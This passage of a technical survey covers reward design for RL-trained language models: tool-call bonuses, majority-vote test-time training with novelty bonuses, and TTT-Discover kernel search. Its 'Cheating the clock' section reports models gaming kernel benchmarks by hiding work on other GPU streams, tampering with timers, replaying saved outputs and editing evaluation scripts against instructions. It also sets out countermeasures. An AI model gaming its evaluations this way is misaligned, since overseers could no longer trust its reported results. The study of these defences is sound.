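The success term can itself also be a product. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) trained an assistant for financial advisers and scored its correctness by multiplying three numbers: whether every tool it named exists, the share of required tools it called, and the accuracy of the parameters it passed. If the assistant calls all the right tools with entirely wrong parameters, the product is 0, while an average would be 0.67.

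On 500 of the company's own queries, the agent trained with the multiplied score made tool errors on 15 percent and completed 88 percent. Adding the three numbers instead gave 22 and 80 percent, and a plain reward for success or failure gave 21 and 82 percent. Partial credit therefore helped only when the parts were multiplied.

The efficiency term in this reward, however, does not depend on completing the task. It is worth 1 for an attempt with no more steps than the reference solution and falls to 0 at twice that number. Correctness and valid formatting are also worth up to 1 each. On a task that needs four calls, an attempt that makes one correct call and stops earns 1 for format, 0.25 for correctness and 1 for efficiency, a total of 2.25. An attempt that makes all four required calls and four redundant ones earns 1 for format, 1 for correctness and 0 for efficiency, a total of 2, so the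 reward favours the incomplete attempt.

Liu does not report that the assistant learned to do this. Removing the efficiency term reduced completion from 88 to 85 percent. Perhaps complete attempts were rarely long enough for the problem to arise, since the assistant averaged fewer than three rounds of calls per query. The efficiency term would be riskier on tasks with dozens of calls.

### Padding a solved task

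Gating also works with a bonus for calls. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, want their search agent to make more calls, because a search engine can miss a page when the query uses the wrong name for something. A judge grades the answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and repetition, an attempt with N calls earns

R = 0.9y × (1 + min(0.005N, 0.15))

The agent gets no reward for a wrong answer, however many search calls it makes. For a fully correct answer, it gets 0.9 plus a bonus of 0.0045 per call, up to 0.135 for 30 calls. The bonus is too small to make up for a worse answer, since a mostly correct answer with 30 calls gets 0.776, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls.

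But an agent can still raise its reward by making unnecessary calls after it has solved the task. If it finds the answer after five calls, making 25 more before it replies adds 0.1125. The researchers cap the total reward, so if the cap is 1, extra calls stop adding reward at the 23rd call instead of the 30th. The penalty of 0.05 for each detected repetition removes the gain from repeating the same content, but not from searching for something new and irrelevant.

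When every attempt in a group is fully correct, the weight of the bonus cancels out, as it did in Yu Wang's experiment, and training favours the attempt with the most calls.

The trained 9B model beat its starting point on all three tests, by 8.7 points on XBench, 3.9 on WebWalkerQA and 2.1 on BrowseComp-ZH. Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown. They did test the agent without a longer context and without a rule that removes old search results from the context, and accuracy fell by 6 to 37 points when either was missing. The trained agent averaged 55 calls per question, well past the point where the bonus stops, so something else must account for many of them.

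### When every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group fails, gating keeps a bonus from dominating training, but it also leaves the agent without guidance on the tasks where it most needs to improve. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which needs at least one correct attempt to set C<sub>min</sub>.

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give partial credit for failed attempts. Their agent handles customer-service tasks in which tools time out, return errors or give out-of-date information. A success earns 1, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, with a minimum of 0.3. A failure earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent completed, so the slowest success earns at least as much as the best failure. Without partial credit, all attempts at a given task earned the same reward in 38 percent of the training tasks.

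A further factor cuts the reward for repetitive attempts, reducing it to zero if the agent makes the same call at least four times. Even with this factor, training without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model collapsed within 30 rounds as the repetition rate passed 80 percent. When all the attempts in a group are repetitive, they all earn zero, so the factor no longer gives better attempts a higher reward.

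In some training tasks, the researchers blocked every route to a solution, so the agent should stop and hand the problem over. They chose not to reward stopping because the agent might then give up on tasks it could solve. After training, a 4B model completed 26.4 percent of new tasks with faulty tools, up from 20.1 percent, and did about as well as before when the tools worked. No comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

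### Charging less on hard tasks

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that large charges early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. They make this point about an earlier method and did not test it directly, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.1. If a call raises a beginner's chance of success by only 5 percentage points, it lowers the average reward by 0.05. Training then discourages calls before the agent gets the practice that might raise the gain to 30 points. S1-VL also began avoiding tools early in training, when answering directly was more reliable.

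Their method compares attempts with and without tools. In each group of 16, at least two attempts must work without tools, which shows whether the model can solve the problem unaided. Let d be the share of attempts that fail, and let k be the number of calls an attempt makes beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. The algorithm multiplies the attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d)e<sup>−k</sup>

Attempts that use no tools keep their full reward. For a correct attempt with two extra calls, the reward is multiplied by 0.24 if 14 of the 16 attempts succeed and by 0.89 if only two do. The penalty is therefore small while the agent is failing and grows as it improves. Kimi's Toggle similarly enforces a token budget only on problems the model can already solve.

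Because the printed formula uses multiplication, extra calls shrink negative rewards as well as positive ones. A badly formatted attempt earns −1, but on the easier problem above, two extra calls would raise that to −0.24.

The table compares a 7B model trained with this method against one trained with ordinary GRPO. The knowledge scores measure how closely the models' answers match the reference answers.

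| Tasks | GRPO | With tool-free attempts and scaled charges |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics tests | 60.2% / 0.96 calls | 63.5% / 0.99 calls |
| Four knowledge tests | 46.8% / 2.87 calls | 51.6% / 2.08 calls |

The method also gives extra weight to words the model was unsure of in correct answers, which accounts for part of the gain. The charge still seems to matter on questions that need searches. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, removing the charge raised calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2.

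In mathematics, the agent did not learn to skip unnecessary tool calls. The untrained 7B model solves 90.2 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K without any tools. After training, the agent scored 92.0 percent but still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under GRPO. One possible reason is that the tool-free attempts came from a modified prompt that prohibited tools, so the model may have learned to answer directly only when told to.

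## Language models that train on their own majority vote, with a bonus for rare answers

When a language model trains without an answer key, agreement with its own majority vote can serve as the success term. This often raises accuracy considerably, but it also makes the model's answers more alike, so the right answer can disappear when the most common one is wrong. Several researchers have therefore added a novelty term that rewards unusual answers or reasoning.

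### Rewarding agreement

The method and the name "test-time reinforcement learning" come from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. For each problem, training works as follows.

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. Half of the solutions go into training. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
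4. GRPO updates the model, which then supplies the votes for the next round.

With this method, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. The model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. After training, its average single answer was more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, so it did more than copy its original votes. As the model improves, its majority votes become more accurate labels for further training.

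The method works even where the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right label only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer still correctly earns 0 if it differs from a wrong label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit." Such hits were common because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6 percent of them.

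The 92 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because the errors include the rewards that have the most influence on training. When the label is wrong, every solution that earns a reward of 1 is wrong. If those solutions are 16.6 percent of the group, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45.

### How the right answer disappears

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 15. Four of them are 12, two are 15, and two are other numbers. The most common answer is 12, so 12 becomes the label. Each 12 gets an advantage of +1 and every other answer gets −1, including the two correct ones. The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens as training makes 12 more likely.

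| Stage | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | Other answers | Chance that 15 appears among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| Later | 80% | 10% | 10% | 57% |
| Later still | 96% | 2% | 2% | 15% |

At the last stage, all eight answers are 12 in about 72 percent of groups, so the model learns nothing from those groups. In nearly all the others, 12 wins the vote and becomes even more likely.

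*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems through this kind of training. Most of the gain in accuracy came from problems the model already solved some of the time. More problems went from right to wrong than were truly learned, and the damage was irreversible once the majority vote settled on a wrong answer.

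Researchers usually measure this loss with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer. A model that finds the right answer only occasionally has a much higher pass@16 than pass@1. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the AIME 2024 problems. Its pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent, but its pass@16 fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. Because the two scores were equal after training, the model must have solved the same five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the rest.

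### Adding novelty to the vote

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote and also pays for unusual reasoning. It converts the text of each solution into a vector so that it can measure how similar two solutions are. A solution's novelty is

u = 1 − (s + m)/2

Here s is its average similarity to the other solutions on its side of the vote, and m is its similarity to the closest match anywhere in the group. EVOL-RL rescales u to run from 0 to 1, separately for majority and minority solutions, and calls the result ũ. The rewards are then:

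- 0.5 + 0.5ũ for a solution that agrees with the majority
- −1 + 0.5ũ for one that disagrees
- −1 for one without a valid answer

A majority solution earns at least 0.5 and a minority solution at most −0.5, so novelty can't outweigh the vote. Gwak and Ritter add a small bonus to TTRL that can't outweigh the vote either, but it goes only to majority solutions and rewards patterns in the model's confidence instead of novelty. This bonus raised a 1.7B model's average on four benchmarks by about two points over plain TTRL.

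EVOL-RL guards against collapse in two other ways. It rewards the model for keeping its choice of each next token uncertain, and it loosens the cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on AIME 2024 problems without their answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% / 32.4% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
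| TTRL | 16.7% / 16.7% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 17.7% / 35.6% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% / 40.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |

Most of the improvement over TTRL here comes from the other two measures. Novelty mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500, where removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0 percent.

In the MATH-500 runs, Zhou and colleagues also measured the share of problems with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct solution in the minority. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent under TTRL and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent under EVOL-RL.

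DARE, from Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the all-or-nothing vote. Suppose n of M solutions give a particular answer, and let u now be the model's average uncertainty per token in those solutions. DARE divides n by u for each answer and scales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives each answer a share p. The reward is

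R = p + α(1 − n/M)(1 − u)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and DARE discards answers with a very small share. In an example from Du and colleagues, a wrong answer has seven votes and the right one has four. The right answer earns no reward under majority voting, but earns 0.24 plus the bonus under DARE. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE scored 19.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 for TTRL, and its average gain across five benchmarks was 2.6 points.

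The bonus in DARE does not reward rarity as directly as the formula suggests. If the model is equally uncertain about every answer, p is simply n/M, and the reward becomes

R = α(1 − u) + [1 − α(1 − u)] × n/M

This is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the answer's share of the votes. Group normalisation removes the constant and the multiple, so the advantages are the same as with no bonus. The bonus changes the advantages only when the model is more certain of some answers than of others. Du and colleagues observed that many correct minority answers have low uncertainty, which may be why the method helps.

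### Three regimes

Designers generally choose the strength of such terms by trial and error. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong the terms need to be. They consider one problem in isolation and describe the model by the probability it gives to each possible answer. They treat training as moving these probabilities smoothly in the direction of the average update. A distribution is stable if training restores it after a small disturbance. They call any term that keeps the probability spread over many answers "exploration", and they find three regimes as its strength c increases.

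- Below a lower boundary, the only stable outcome is collapse onto one answer.
- Above an upper boundary, the only stable outcomes are spread over many answers.
- Between the boundaries, both kinds of outcome are stable, and the starting point decides which one the model reaches.

They derive exact boundaries for a simple case in which each solution earns the probability that another one agrees with it, while exploration pulls all n possible answers toward equal probability. The lower boundary is 1/n and the upper one is n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.1 and about 0.28 for ten answers. Between them, suppose the leading answer starts with a probability M below one half and the others are equally likely. Exploration then prevents collapse only if

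c > M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1)

With ten answers, this threshold is 0.18 when the leading answer starts at 20 percent and 0.27 when it starts at 40 percent. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early on, before any answer has a large lead.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, but it doesn't count as exploration in this sense. Zuo and colleagues found that a higher temperature helped training on hard problems, but in Hwang and Hwang's simulation it changes only how fast the model collapses. In 62 of 64 simulated runs, the model collapsed onto the same answer whatever the temperature.

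### Before or after the division

For TTRL itself, Hwang and Hwang study a bonus that depends only on how rare an answer is. If N of the G answers in a group are the same, each of them gets

b = −log(N/G)

With natural logarithms, a unique answer in a group of eight gets log 8, or about 2.08, and an answer that all eight share gets 0. A designer can multiply b by c and add the product either to the reward, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, or to the advantage afterwards.

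Suppose the model has nearly collapsed, and a group contains seven 12s and one 15. With the bonus added before the division, each 12 earns 1 + c log(8/7) and the 15 earns c log 8. The 15 earns more when

c log 8 − c log(8/7) = c log 7 > 1

The threshold is therefore 1/log 7, or about 0.51. For a group of G answers, it is 1/log(G − 1).

If the designer adds the bonus after the division, c must be larger for the 15 to score higher than the 12s. The majority rewards in this group have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so dividing by it widens the gap between the 12s and the 15 from 1 to about 3.02. The division doesn't enlarge the bonus, so c log 7 must now exceed 3.02, which puts the threshold for c at about 1.55. The table gives the advantages in this group at c = 0.6.

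| Bonus | Each 12 | The 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Added before the division | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Added after the division | +0.23 | −1.62 |

Near collapse, a bonus added before the division has no effect until it is large enough to change which reward is larger. The group contains only two different rewards, and the division preserves which one is larger but not by how much. At c = 0.45, just below the threshold, the advantages are exactly the same as without a bonus.

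A model that still gives varied answers needs a somewhat weaker bonus after the division than one that has already collapsed. The next table gives the thresholds for problems with unlimited possible answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated them assuming that one answer is the most likely and the rest are equally likely.

| Group size | Before the division | After it, varied answers | After it, nearly collapsed |
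|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

For a model that starts with varied answers, adding the bonus after the division multiplies the threshold by 2.3 to 2.7. Timing also matters in large groups. With groups of 64, a bonus of 1 added after the division would prevent a collapse but could not reverse one.

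### The experiment at 0.6

With a strength of 0.6 and groups of eight, the theory predicts that the bonus will work if applied before the division and fail if applied after it. Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the known answers to choose problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them, but did not use those answers in training. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95 percent of the sampled answers were the same, and left out problems on which the model's answers varied little to begin with.

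| Training | Random seeds | Problems collapsed after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6 | 66–79% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 6 | 0–2% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 5 | 62–77% |

The ranges are far apart, so the placement made the difference. In runs at other strengths, with three seeds, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 with the bonus placed before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 with it placed after. Both ranges contain the predicted values but are too wide to confirm the exact ratio. Two runs with strong bonuses stopped giving answers in the required format.

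Hwang and Hwang also tested other group sizes, from 8 to 64, on 64 multiple-choice questions that a related model answered with a single letter. For both placements, every run that started from varied answers collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

### More right answers among the samples, fewer at the first try

By preventing the collapse, the bonus raised pass@32 on the 128 problems to 71.0 percent, from 56.1 percent without the bonus, but it lowered pass@1 from 48.1 to 36.5 percent. Pass@1 was 35.4 percent before training, so the bonus eliminated nearly all of TTRL's gain in single-answer accuracy.

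A user who asks once and takes the answer would be better off without the bonus. The extra right answers it produces are useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang tested this by having a separate model score the reasoning steps in 32 solutions and choose the best one. On these problems, this method reached 56.9 percent accuracy when the language model was trained with the bonus and 52.6 percent when it was trained on the vote alone. It did best, at 60.3 percent, when the language model had not been trained on the vote at all.

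The problems chosen make this a hard test for TTRL, which did not improve the accuracy of the majority answer on them. Zhou and colleagues report a higher pass@1 than TTRL, as do Du and colleagues, but on benchmarks where TTRL usually helps. Both groups' novelty terms also depend on more than how rare an answer is, so Hwang and Hwang's thresholds don't apply to them directly.

### Why rarity can't correct a wrong majority

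A bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples, but Hwang and Hwang prove that in their model it can't make that answer the most likely if another answer starts out more likely. To overtake 12, the answer 15 would first have to become equally likely. At that point, the vote and the bonus would treat the two answers identically, so they would stay equally likely.

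Real training differs from this model because sampling is random and a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning on one problem can change the answers to another. The answers to some collapsed questions in the multiple-choice test did switch to a different letter, but the switches were unrelated to which letter was correct, so they can't be relied on to fix wrong answers.

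Correcting a wrong majority vote requires information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and separately marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search.

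DARE also takes into account how uncertain the model is about each answer. If the seven solutions with the wrong answer have an uncertainty of 0.5 and the four with the right answer have 0.2, dividing votes by uncertainty gives 14 to the wrong answer and 20 to the right one, so the minority answer earns more. This helps only if the model is more certain when it is right. If it is more certain of a wrong answer, the same calculation can overturn a correct majority.

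### Novelty paid only to correct answers

When a checker knows the right answer, a designer can limit the novelty term to correct solutions. *ExTra*, a method from Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, does this for mathematics problems. It remembers earlier solutions to each problem, and a correct solution with an ordinary GRPO advantage A gets

A + γ(1 − m)

Here m is the new solution's highest similarity to any remembered solution or to another in its group, and γ is the weight.

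With Qwen3-1.7B, the novelty term alone raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks from 47.1 to 51.1 percent and pass@16 from 66.4 to 70.6 percent. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0 and 73.2 percent. Restarting without the novelty term raised pass@1 by only 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, also reward novelty only in correct solutions, but they measure it by how improbable the reasoning is under a frozen copy of the model. They trained a 7B model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. Training without the bonus made the model try out hypotheses 70 percent less often and backtrack 80 percent less often. The bonus restored much of this behaviour and raised pass@32 on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard from 29 to 36 percent.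 The gain in pass@1 was modest.

A novelty bonus lowered pass@1 in Hwang and Hwang's experiments but not in these, probably because here the bonus never conflicts with correctness. In TTRL, a bonus for rare answers moves probability away from the most common answer even when that answer is correct.

### Why the recommendations differ

Hu and colleagues add novelty after the division by the group's standard deviation, whereas Hwang and Hwang add their bonus before it, where it works at a much lower strength. Hu and colleagues argue that adding novelty to the raw reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation and so distorts the reward for being correct. For example, suppose all six solutions in a group are correct, and five have a novelty of 0.1 and one has 0.3. Adding novelty before the division gives the unusual solution an advantage of +2.24 and the other five −0.45 each, and the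 weight cancels as it did for Yu Wang's prediction bonus. Training would then discourage five correct solutions. Adding novelty after the division, with γ at 0.5, gives 0.15 to the unusual solution and 0.05 to each of the others.

With a reliable checker, the designer wants correctness to dominate and novelty to distinguish between correct solutions, so it helps that γ fixes the size of the bonus. In TTRL, the vote itself causes the collapse, so the bonus has to outweigh the vote when nearly all the answers agree. If the bonus is added before the division, the division increases the vote reward and the bonus by the same factor, and c still sets how much rarity counts relative to agreement. A bonus added after the division can also prevent collapse, but it needs a larger c because the division has increased only the vote reward. A designer therefore can't carry over a weight from one placement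 to the other.

Adding novelty after the division may not be essential, even when a checker is available. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base using known answers and including novelty in the raw reward. Together with EVOL-RL's two other measures, this raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7 points over ordinary GRPO. Their reward can give a correct but ordinary solution a negative advantage, as in the example of the six solutions, but this evidently did not stop the model from improving.

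## Training on a single problem to find a record solution

If a program can score a model's solutions directly, the model doesn't need an answer key or a majority vote. For a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the scoring program can check whether the result is correct and measure how long the kernel takes. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on one such problem and keeps only the best solution it finds.

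For a kernel, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the running time, or zero if the kernel gives wrong results or takes too long. Speed usually belongs in the efficiency term, but here it is the success term, so the designer has no weight to set. A wrong kernel can't outscore a right one as long as the correctness check catches it, and the reward also depends on measuring the running time accurately.

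### Why the average is the wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which makes sense for a model that people will use many times. The average can be the wrong goal when only the best solution matters. Suppose the reward is 1,000 divided by the running time in microseconds. A cautious policy always writes a kernel that takes 2,000 microseconds, so its average reward is 0.5. A risky policy writes a 4,000-microsecond kernel 99 percent of the time and a 1,000-microsecond kernel 1 percent of the time, for an average of about 0.26. The cautious policy is therefore better by the measure that ordinary training maximises. But in 512 attempts, the risky policy has a 99.4 percent chance of writing the 1,000-microsecond kernel at least once.

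Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that getting from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds may take a breakthrough, yet it raises the reward by only about 5 percent. Their objective for attempts from a given starting point is

J = log E[e<sup>βR</sup>]

Here E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much weight the best ones get. The objective ranks policies by their average reward when β is very small and by their best attempt when β is very large. In the example, the risky policy ranks higher once β exceeds about 9. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, the advantage of an attempt is e<sup>βR</sup> divided by the average of e<sup>βR</sup>, minus 1. The table compares this advantage with GRPO's for an invented group of four attempts.

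| Reward | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under GRPO | −1.36 | −0.54 | +0.78 | +1.11 |
| Advantage with β = 8 | −0.99 | −0.95 | +0.22 | +1.72 |

A constant β was hard to choose because a large value made early training unstable, while a small one left almost no advantage late in training, when improvements were tiny. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting point, raising it when the rewards in a group are close together so that a gain of a few microseconds still affects training. Like dividing by the standard deviation, this can also magnify timing noise.

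### Building on earlier solutions

Most attempts start from a solution that the model found earlier. The method chooses the starting solution with the highest value of

Q + cP√(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best reward earned by any attempt starting from that solution, or the solution's own reward if there have been no such attempts. P is higher for solutions that rank higher, n counts how often the method has built on the solution or its descendants, and T is the total number of such expansions. The constant c sets the strength of the second part, which is in effect a novelty bonus for solutions the method has rarely built on. This bonus is used only to choose starting points and is never added to the reward, so training can't teach the model to collect it.

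A run has 50 updates, each using 8 groups of 64 attempts. These 25,600 attempts cost about $500 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The next table shows what each part contributed on TriMul, an operation used in the protein-structure model AlphaFold. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Reuses solutions? | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 5,352 |
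| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Adjusted β | No | 5,274 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Constant β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Reuse made the largest difference, but beating the human entry also required the new objective. Training on the average reward added almost nothing in either case. These results come from single runs, so the smaller gaps mean little.

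### Records and near misses

The main results cover four fields. The fourth column shows the best of 25,600 samples from the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human | Earlier AI | Sampling only | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
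| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős figure is an upper bound on a constant in a combinatorial problem from 1955. In the programming contest, the search started from an AI-written program that would have placed fifth. The TriMul kernel ran in 2,198 microseconds on an older A100 GPU, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry, even though kernels were timed only on the H100 during training. TTT-Discover fell just short of the record on another mathematical inequality and did not beat the top human entry in a second kernel competition. On the single-cell task, OpenEvolve, which searches without training its model, scored 0.70 with the same number of attempts, so training added little there.

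Other systems have since overtaken several of these results. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSTTT*, list a bound of 0.380859 for the Erdős problem and report that their own TriMul kernel takes 1,095 microseconds. When they timed TTT-Discover's kernel on their H100, it took 1,291 microseconds instead of 1,161. Even without cheating, running times depend on the test setup, so kernels need to be timed on the same machine to establish a record.

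### Cheating the clock

A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks in which a model writes faster versions of standard operations, originally timed only the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model in training learned to move work to other streams, which the timer did not measure. This happened in 82 of 250 generated programs and produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Making the timer wait for every stream to finish fixed the problem.

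The correctness check also had a flaw that could let a kernel pass after computing only part of the result. According to *Kevin* (2025), KernelBench ran the reference program immediately before the model's kernel, which could then reuse the memory holding the reference output, where the rest of the correct answer was already stored.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of hack that occurred during training. In one, the model called the standard operation it was supposed to replace, then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. The developers used a program to trace which code could run, and a language model to judge whether the kernel did real work.

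For *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at a lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels tampered with functions such as the timer, 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during timing.

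Whether an optimisation counts as cheating depends on the rules. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernels also use lower precision. The competition's organisers accepted this because it was within the stated tolerances, though they warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. A designer who wants full precision has to require it in the correctness check, because a reward for speed encourages lower precision.

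Hidden tests catch much of this, but not all of it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 winning kernels that had passed hidden tests and still beat a stronger baseline. An audit with two language models as judges uncovered six confirmed hacks.

### Keeping the measurement out of reach

Anyone can recompute the bounds for the mathematical problems in TTT-Discover from the published solutions, so a false record is easy to expose. A kernel's running time is harder to confirm afterwards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed kernels on remote machines and had the competition's organisers review them.

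*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, requires the submitted kernel to do the work and stay on the chip. The evaluator must check every output and control the timing. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a complete AI system and measures the system's speed and accuracy from separate processes. If the kernel hides work on another stream, the system either waits for that work or produces wrong outputs.

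The evaluation code needs protection. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents sometimes tried to modify the evaluation script despite instructions not to, so the researchers restored the original before every evaluation.

Ma and colleagues' method, HarnessTTT, raises this problem in a different form. It leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to write its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around it. The second model's tools could interfere with the evaluation, so Ma and colleagues limit what they can do:

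- A tool can request a score but can't see how the evaluator computes it, and it has no access to reference answers or the network.
- Each tool must pass an automatic code inspection and a test in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
- A failing tool gets at most two repairs, and a candidate that needed one earns −1 even if its score improved.
- The published score that sets the scale of the reward never appears in a prompt or tool.

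Ma and colleagues have not released the sandbox or the checking code, so outsiders can't yet verify these protections. They also set aside the results on two tasks as suspect. On one of these, their system scored 0.968, compared with 0.799 for the best earlier system.

Valid solutions that fall short also earn negative rewards, so without the −1 penalty for outright failure, an agent could score better by failing than by producing one of these solutions. Cursor's Composer had a similar problem, where broken tool calls once scored better.

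### Four ways to score progress

Improvements become smaller as a search approaches the record, so HarnessTTT rewards each attempt according to how much of the remaining gap to a published score it closes. Like Cursor, Ma and colleagues do not divide advantages by the standard deviation. On two mathematical tasks, GRPO, which does divide by it, finished at 0.38 and 0.26 on a scale where their method finished at 1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the division, because their method also gives extra weight to the best candidate and each version ran only once.

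ARTS, a system from Juneja and colleagues, runs machine-learning experiments. One model, the "scientist", chooses an earlier experiment to build on and proposes a change, and another model writes the code. They also trained a scientist with 4 billion parameters on the task it was working on, and compared four rewards. They report results on a scale where 0 is the starting score and 1 is the best human score, and average them over an image-classification task and two strategy games.

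| An attempt earns 1 if its score | Otherwise it earns | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the starting score | 0 | 0.210 |
| Beats the best score so far | 0 | 0.290 |
| Is at least 0.80 | −0.5, 0 or 0.2 | 0.294 |
| Reaches the 70th percentile of scores so far | −0.5 if invalid, −0.2 if below the starting score, 0 if in between | 1.033 |

The rules differ mainly in the threshold they set for a reward. Once most attempts beat the starting score, the first rule gives them all the same reward and the model has little to learn from. The second rule rewards very few attempts, because new records are rare. A fixed threshold of 0.80 suits none of the three tasks, assuming it applies to raw scores. Image classification and one game start above it, at 0.848 and 1.023, while the best human score in the other game is only 0.5. The percentile rule raises the threshold as the search improves.

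However, the result of 1.033 is doubtful. The three raw scores behind it are within 0.001 of those reported elsewhere in the paper for ARTS with OpenAI's o3 as the scientist, a setup without test-time training. The trained 4B model's scores on these tasks work out to a mean of 0.76, compared with 0.71 without training. If the o3 scores were put in the table by mistake, the percentile rule still did best, but training with it added little. The other three rules would then have done much worse than no training, unless those runs had smaller budgets.

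### Adding curiosity to TTT-Discover

Training that concentrates on the best attempts may lead a model to abandon an idea that scores poorly at first but could improve. To counter this, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for steps that are hard to predict.

1. A small network learns to predict the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen.
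2. The algorithm rescales the prediction errors across the whole update, so that unusually large errors become positive and small ones negative.
3. It keeps the result, b, only where the model chose a token other than its most likely one.
4. It adds ηb to that token's advantage. The weight η starts at 0.3 or 0.5 and declines during training.

The algorithm adds the bonus to the advantage after processing the task reward, so η keeps its effect. It also leaves out groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, so the bonus can't dominate training when all attempts fail, the way Yu Wang's prediction bonus did.

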